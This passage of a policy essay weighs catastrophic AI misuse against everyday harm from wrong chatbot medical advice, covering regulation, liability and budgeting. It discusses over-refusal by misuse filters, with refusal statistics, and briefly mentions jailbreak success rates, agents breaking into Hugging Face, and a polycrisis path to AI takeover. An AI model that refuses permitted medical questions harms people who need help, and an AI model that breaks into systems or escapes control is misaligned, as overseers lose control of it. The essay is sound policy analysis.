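| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Probably not | The toll is large enough, but it builds up slowly, OpenAI can correct the advice, and bad advice is not new |
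| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | The deaths involve no weapon, sabotage or automated research |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Probably not | Wrong advice comes from a lack of ability, and the thresholds are for dangerous abilities |
| California's SB 53 | No | No single incident harms more than 50 people, and none of the three causes is present |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | The test is similar, and the act is not yet in force |
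| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In part | Developers must report deaths they link to a model, and regulators could argue that the risk is systemic |
| California's SB 243 | Mostly not | Its safety duties concern suicide, self-harm and the protection of minors |
| US medical-device rules | Only for some products | The company would have to intend the chatbot for diagnosis or treatment |
| UK Online Safety Act | Probably not | Honest but wrong advice is rarely illegal content |
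| Negligence, product liability and consumer protection | Yes | Families must prove what caused each death, or states must prove deception |

Someone could argue with the first row, because every death is irreversible. But OpenAI's criterion concerns the outcome as a whole.

If one faulty update caused all 10,000 deaths in a week, a lawyer might persuade a court that this was a single incident under SB 53. The case would still fall outside the law's definition, because the chatbot didn't help with a weapon, do something that would be a crime if a person did it, or escape anyone's control.

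If the same 10,000 people died in one outbreak caused by a weapon someone built with expert-level help from a model, the deaths would meet the definitions in California and New York and OpenAI's standard for severe harm. In California, 51 deaths would be enough, and the scattered errors cause more than that in two days.

The EU comes closest to covering the scattered deaths. Under the Code, a signatory has to report even a single death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. But if a user dies at home after stopping a drug, the developer may never find out. The duty will lead to few reports unless doctors or families also have an easy way to report deaths.

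### The case for dividing harms this way

In a 1984 paper comparing liability with safety regulation, the economist Steven Shavell argued that the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make people careful when they could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or when they are likely to escape being sued.

Catastrophic misuse fits the first situation. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would do about $22 trillion of damage, far more than any AI company could pay. A bill a tenth as large would also bankrupt the company, so the threat of liability gives it little reason to prevent the worst cases in particular, a problem that rules applied before release don't have.

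Courts are better suited to individual injuries. They can examine a transcript, hear from doctors and set damages for one death, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to fix its product. It can usually do so quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Liability also lets companies choose how to fix the problem, which is useful when nobody yet knows which safeguards work. Requiring every model to pass a long medical trial could delay improvements that save lives.

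### The case against it

Shavell's other situation, in which the person who causes harm is unlikely to be sued, fits everyday harm well. In the example, 10,000 deaths are worth $87.5 billion. If one family in 100 wins $8.75 million, the company pays $875 million, or 1% of the harm it caused. Preventing half of the deaths would save it less than half a billion dollars in damages, so a $1 billion safeguard would cost the company more than it saved in damages, even though it would prevent almost $44 billion of harm. Bad publicity would add to the pressure, but only for deaths that people hear about.

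Proving causation can be even harder than finding the victims. Suppose one million seriously ill people follow a chatbot's advice, and this raises their risk of death from 2% to 3%. Then 30,000 die, 10,000 of them because of the advice. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and with only these statistics, each family can show only a one-in-three chance. All 30,000 families could lose, even though the company caused 10,000 deaths. A transcript in which the chatbot told someone to stop a vital drug would make that family's case much stronger, but it wouldn't help families whose relatives got vaguer advice.

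Consumer protection suits avoid part of this problem because they focus on deception, but the penalty then depends on what the company told its customers and may have little to do with how many died. A company could also be honest about an unsafe chatbot. Better warnings would help some users, but they wouldn't make the chatbot's answers more accurate.

Other industries face rules before release for harms that occur one person at a time, so the division isn't inevitable. Drug companies must run trials before they sell a medicine and report injuries afterwards, even though most side effects will never kill 50 people in one incident. A similar rule could require chatbots to meet a minimum standard on urgent medical questions, with a faster process for small updates. Such a rule would be much easier to justify for a product that gives personal medical advice than for every general-purpose model.

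Lawmakers could also count deaths per year instead of per incident. The 10,000 scattered deaths would far exceed a threshold of 50 deaths a year, but regulators would have to estimate how many deaths the advice causes and how many it prevents. An incident threshold is much simpler to apply, because a regulator can usually tell when 50 people have died in the same attack.

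## Deciding where the next unit of effort should go

The next million dollars should go where it prevents the most harm, which may not be the larger risk. A large risk can be a poor choice if nobody knows how to reduce it, or if others have already paid for the most effective measures.

### Why the larger risk need not come first

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written mainly for people choosing a career, multiplies three factors:

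good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources from one extra dollar, so it is high when few people are working on the problem. 80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last.

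The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Current spending a year | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Share of deaths that doubling the spending would prevent | 5% | 10% |
| Deaths that the next $10 million would prevent | About 9 | About 117 |

The next $10 million should go to the smaller risk, where it prevents about 14 times as many deaths. That advantage shrinks as spending on the smaller risk grows, and disappears at about $333 million a year. If someone could also move the existing money, the best split would give the larger risk three times as much as the smaller one, even though the next $10 million should go to the smaller one.

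The answer reverses if current spending on the larger risk is below $60 million, but there appear to be no public figures on how companies, governments and donors divide money or staff between misuse and everyday harm. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) made a rough count of papers at one conference on language models. About 80% dealt with making models better, and 10–20% concerned safety, depending on how generously one counts. This suggests that safety gets much less attention than capability, but it doesn't show how researchers divide their safety work between misuse and everyday harm.

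*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The objection is strongest for projects that achieve little until they reach a certain size. If a trial needs 125,000 people in each group to detect a change in deaths, paying for 5,000 may teach researchers almost nothing. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look better than broad ones, so it would be unfair to compare the best biosecurity project with everyday harm in general. A fair comparison would use specific projects on both sides.

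*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that dealing with the worst danger first and then the next can also be a mistake. In one of its examples, two disasters would each halve a society's future consumption. The society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert one, but only 60% to avert both. If each costs 35% to avert, it should avert only one, because the first sacrifice makes the second more painful. This result applies to spending large enough to affect a whole economy, and no AI company's safety budget is that large. But a fixed budget can have a similar effect. If $100 million can pay for one project that prevents 500 deaths or two that prevent 300 each, the two smaller projects are better.

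### Putting catastrophic misuse first

People who put catastrophic misuse first argue that prevention matters most where the first failure could kill millions before anyone had learned from it. This view doesn't require giving great weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people normally pay for safety, which implies that they would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is worthwhile, even with no value placed on future generations.

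The danger in Jones's example, a 1% chance of death over 20 years, is more than 300 times the average person's risk in Righetti's model of biological attacks, with its 12,000 deaths a year worldwide. Even so, at Righetti's $8.75 million per life, preventing those deaths would be worth about $105 billion a year. That is a strong argument for spending a lot on biosecurity if the spending works, and it would be just as strong an argument for improving health advice if that advice caused as many net deaths.

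Rapid progress in AI is another reason to start early. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will overturn most current judgements about what AI can't do. If so, a safeguard that takes three years to build would come too late if work on it started only once the danger was obvious. In a cybersecurity example from Carlini, the best model found about 13% of the known flaws in a set of programs when researchers published the test in 2025, and a newer one found 66% later that year. The newer model had 30 attempts, so the figures aren't fully comparable, but a real attacker can also keep trying.

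Fast progress could increase everyday harm too. As evidence that people adopt AI quickly, the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. If that is typical, a single common error could reach very many patients. People can also learn from failed plots, laboratory trials and smaller attacks before the first catastrophe. OpenAI, for example, slowed its largest training run after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But such warnings are useful only if someone is already looking for them and can act on them.

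### Putting present harms first

Everyday harm already has victims, and a company can measure within days whether a new warning reduces dangerous answers about drug interactions.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a useful set of past cases, as car insurers do, nor a precise model, as poker players do. They say the forecasts are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Righetti's 250-fold range fits that description. Peppin and colleagues made a related criticism of the biorisk evidence, though it concerned older models.

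The estimates for health advice are also uncertain, but a large trial could improve them much more than any trial could improve the biological estimates. This is a good reason to spend research money on health advice first, but a weaker reason to spend most of the safety budget there.

Narayanan and Kapoor also only partly support the case for working on better medical answers. The risks they consider most important if AI develops like earlier technologies include inequality, job losses, concentrated power and the decline of the free press. They accept that the risk of biological weapons is real, but object to fighting it mainly by restricting models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they recommend better screening of DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences.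 Such measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. They argue that restricting the leading companies gains only a few months before models that anyone can download catch up.

That is a strong case for funding DNA screening, but not for relying on it alone. SecureBio's test of an early GPT-6.2 Astra suggested that a model without safeguards could help attackers evade the screening that was supposed to make those safeguards unnecessary. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the US government has done too little to build this kind of resilience, and a company releasing a model next month has to consider the screening that exists now.

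### Refusing to choose

Carlini, who works at Anthropic, argues for working on all of these harms. Carlini compares the two camps to people protesting outside a coal plant, some because of the soot on their homes and others because of climate change. Both groups want the plant to pollute less, and neither problem makes the other less real.

Carlini gives three reasons not to treat work on the two kinds of harm as competing. People now making models more capable could move into safety research. Researchers also have different skills, so a good cryptographer may be a poor choice for a study of loneliness. And for now, progress on either kind of harm tends to help with the other. Kapoor has also moved toward this view. According to Carlini, he has said publicly that he regrets writing that existential risk shouldn't "detract" from more immediate harms.

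These reasons apply better to individual researchers than to a manager with one vacancy. Researchers can't easily switch fields, but a manager can move money between fields and has to decide whether to advertise for a virologist or a psychiatrist. Carlini accepts that the argument for choosing would be much stronger if the number of researchers were fixed.

Researchers in AI ethics, which concentrates on harms such as discrimination, and AI safety, which concentrates on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, have so far mostly worked apart. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 3,555 papers from the two fields. A language model classified the papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked some of its work. 95.4% of the papers hardly engaged with the other field, and only 59 brought the concerns of both together. None of those 59 dealt with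 making models robust against attackers, the subject closest to misuse. The two fields don't match everyday harm and misuse exactly, and the study could have missed some papers, but the gap is too large for either problem to explain.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a different reason to take both seriously: lesser harms could combine into a catastrophe. In this scenario, AI causes several harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, which make one another worse, and their combined effect destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example through a lasting dictatorship.

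The second step depends mainly on society losing its ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated attacks could exhaust institutions, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and see no reason to act, and disinformation could make it harder for everyone else to agree on what was wrong. An AI takeover that would fail today might succeed against a society weakened in these ways.

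Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, such as better cyber defence. The model also doesn't turn every everyday harm into a step towards catastrophe. A wrong dose of blood-pressure medicine can kill someone without weakening the government. False answers that lead millions of people to distrust their doctors are different. Suppose an epidemic would kill one million people, or 1.3 million if that trust had gone. With a 0.1% yearly chance of such an epidemic, protecting trust would prevent 300 expected deaths a year, in addition to any deaths from the false answers themselves. (These numbers are invented too.)

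### Where the two compete

Misuse safeguards can cause everyday harm by making models refuse legitimate questions. A question about how a toxin affects the lungs might come from a poisoner, a toxicologist or a parent whose child has swallowed something. If the model refuses all three, the parent gets no help. In NOHARM, recommending nothing did worse than every model, so refusing isn't automatically safe.

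Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to weigh the two costs. If blocking a request removes all of its harm or value, their formula becomes:

case for a restriction = (misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use) × (share of misuses blocked ÷ share of uses blocked)

The restriction is worthwhile if the result is above 1. Suppose there is one misuse for every million legitimate biology questions, and a filter blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate questions. If a legitimate answer is worth $1, the filter is worthwhile when the average misuse would cause more than about $11,000 in expected harm. An attempt with a one-in-a-million chance of starting an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people would cause about $22 million in expected harm.

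The answer can be the opposite for phishing, because a fraudulent email may look just like ordinary marketing. Suppose one request in 1,000 is for phishing, and the filter is as imprecise as a detector of AI-written text OpenAI once released, which caught 26% of its targets and wrongly flagged 9% of everything else. The average phishing request would have to do about $350 of harm to justify blocking. In such cases, Anderljung and Hazell suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating people who make them repeatedly, which affects ordinary users much less than blocking does.

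Few public measurements show how often misuse filters block legitimate requests. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that a filter against weapons questions raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of ordinary Claude conversations. The filter also cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Both the filter and the model are now old.

An average like that can hide a serious problem for specialists. If 2% of conversations were about biology or medicine and all the extra refusals fell on them, the filter would block 19% of those conversations. Companies should therefore report refusal rates separately for legitimate questions from biologists, doctors and patients.

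We can compare the harm from these refusals with the biological risk by counting deaths. People ask ChatGPT about health on 14.6 billion person-days a year. If a filter blocked 0.38% of these, about 55 million would end in a refusal. Suppose the filter also prevented a tenth of the 12,000 added deaths in Righetti's main scenario. The refusals would outweigh that benefit only if more than one in 46,000 of them led to a death. That seems unlikely if people can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but more likely if the refusals fall mainly on emergencies. A company could reduce the harm by giving verified biologists wider access and by testing its filter on urgent medical questions before release.

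The two aims can also conflict over privacy. Reviewing more conversations helps a company find attackers, but it may discourage someone in crisis from confiding in a chatbot. Carlini describes a more extreme case, in which every computer chip reports its calculations to a government authority to prevent dangerous training runs. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone would find this reasonable, but others would consider it an outrageous invasion of privacy.

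### Measures that serve both

Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy "no regret" if it helps no matter how AI develops. Their examples include early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and a duty to report harmful events. In their later essay, they write that both sides of the debate also agree on transparency and outside audits, though the federal government has done little about either.

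Monitoring real use would help with both kinds of harm, but companies need to search for them differently. At the rate in the donated chat histories, a random sample of 100,000 health conversations would contain about 20,000 high-risk ones. If one conversation in a million involved a biological attack, a random sample of that size would have about a 90% chance of containing none. A company can use the same secure database and privacy rules for both, but it needs random samples to measure bad advice and targeted searches to find attackers.

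A shared reporting system would have similar advantages. A hospital could report a patient who stopped a vital drug on a chatbot's advice, and a DNA supplier could report a suspicious order that someone had prepared with a model. Investigators would send the reports to different specialists but record the same basic facts about each, including which model was involved and what the person would probably have done without it. Outside testers could negotiate access to a new model once, then have biologists and emergency doctors test it at the same time.

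Better calibration is a less certain example of work that reduces both misuse and everyday harm. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibrated answers would help patients decide when to see a doctor, but they could also help a would-be attacker notice which laboratory instructions were unreliable, so better calibration mainly reduces everyday harm. Better judgement about who is asking and why would serve both aims more clearly, because it would let a model block more attackers and fewer patients.

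### A decision procedure

Someone dividing a budget could work through five steps:

1. Estimate the yearly harm from each risk, using ranges and the same unit. Subtract what would have happened without the model, including the harm that good answers prevent.
2. Repeat the calculation with the low and high ends of each range. If the same project wins every time, stop refining the estimates. If the winner changes, consider paying for better evidence first. Even a trial as large as Active Site's is cheap if the result could redirect $50 million.
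3. Reserve a minimum for harms that nobody could reverse. No formula gives the right amount, but 20% of the budget might be a reasonable start for a company whose models could help with such an attack. The minimum shouldn't shrink just because a few years pass without a catastrophe. It should still pay only for work that might plausibly reduce the risk.
4. Give the rest to whichever specific project prevents the most harm per extra dollar, and recalculate after each large grant. Count over-refusal as a cost of misuse safeguards, and count benefits to both sides for shared measures such as monitoring.
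5. Write down in advance what evidence would change the split. Carlini recommends if-then statements of this kind because they make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result later.

For example, a company might commit to moving a tenth of its flexible budget to biosecurity if a laboratory trial finds that a model halves the time trained biologists need to complete the tasks. If a trial among people with urgent symptoms finds more deaths in the chatbot group, the money would go to fixing emergency advice. If it finds fewer deaths, reducing needless medical refusals would become more valuable. And if a downloadable model matches the company's own in biology, some of the money for filters should go to DNA screening, because an attacker could use the other model.
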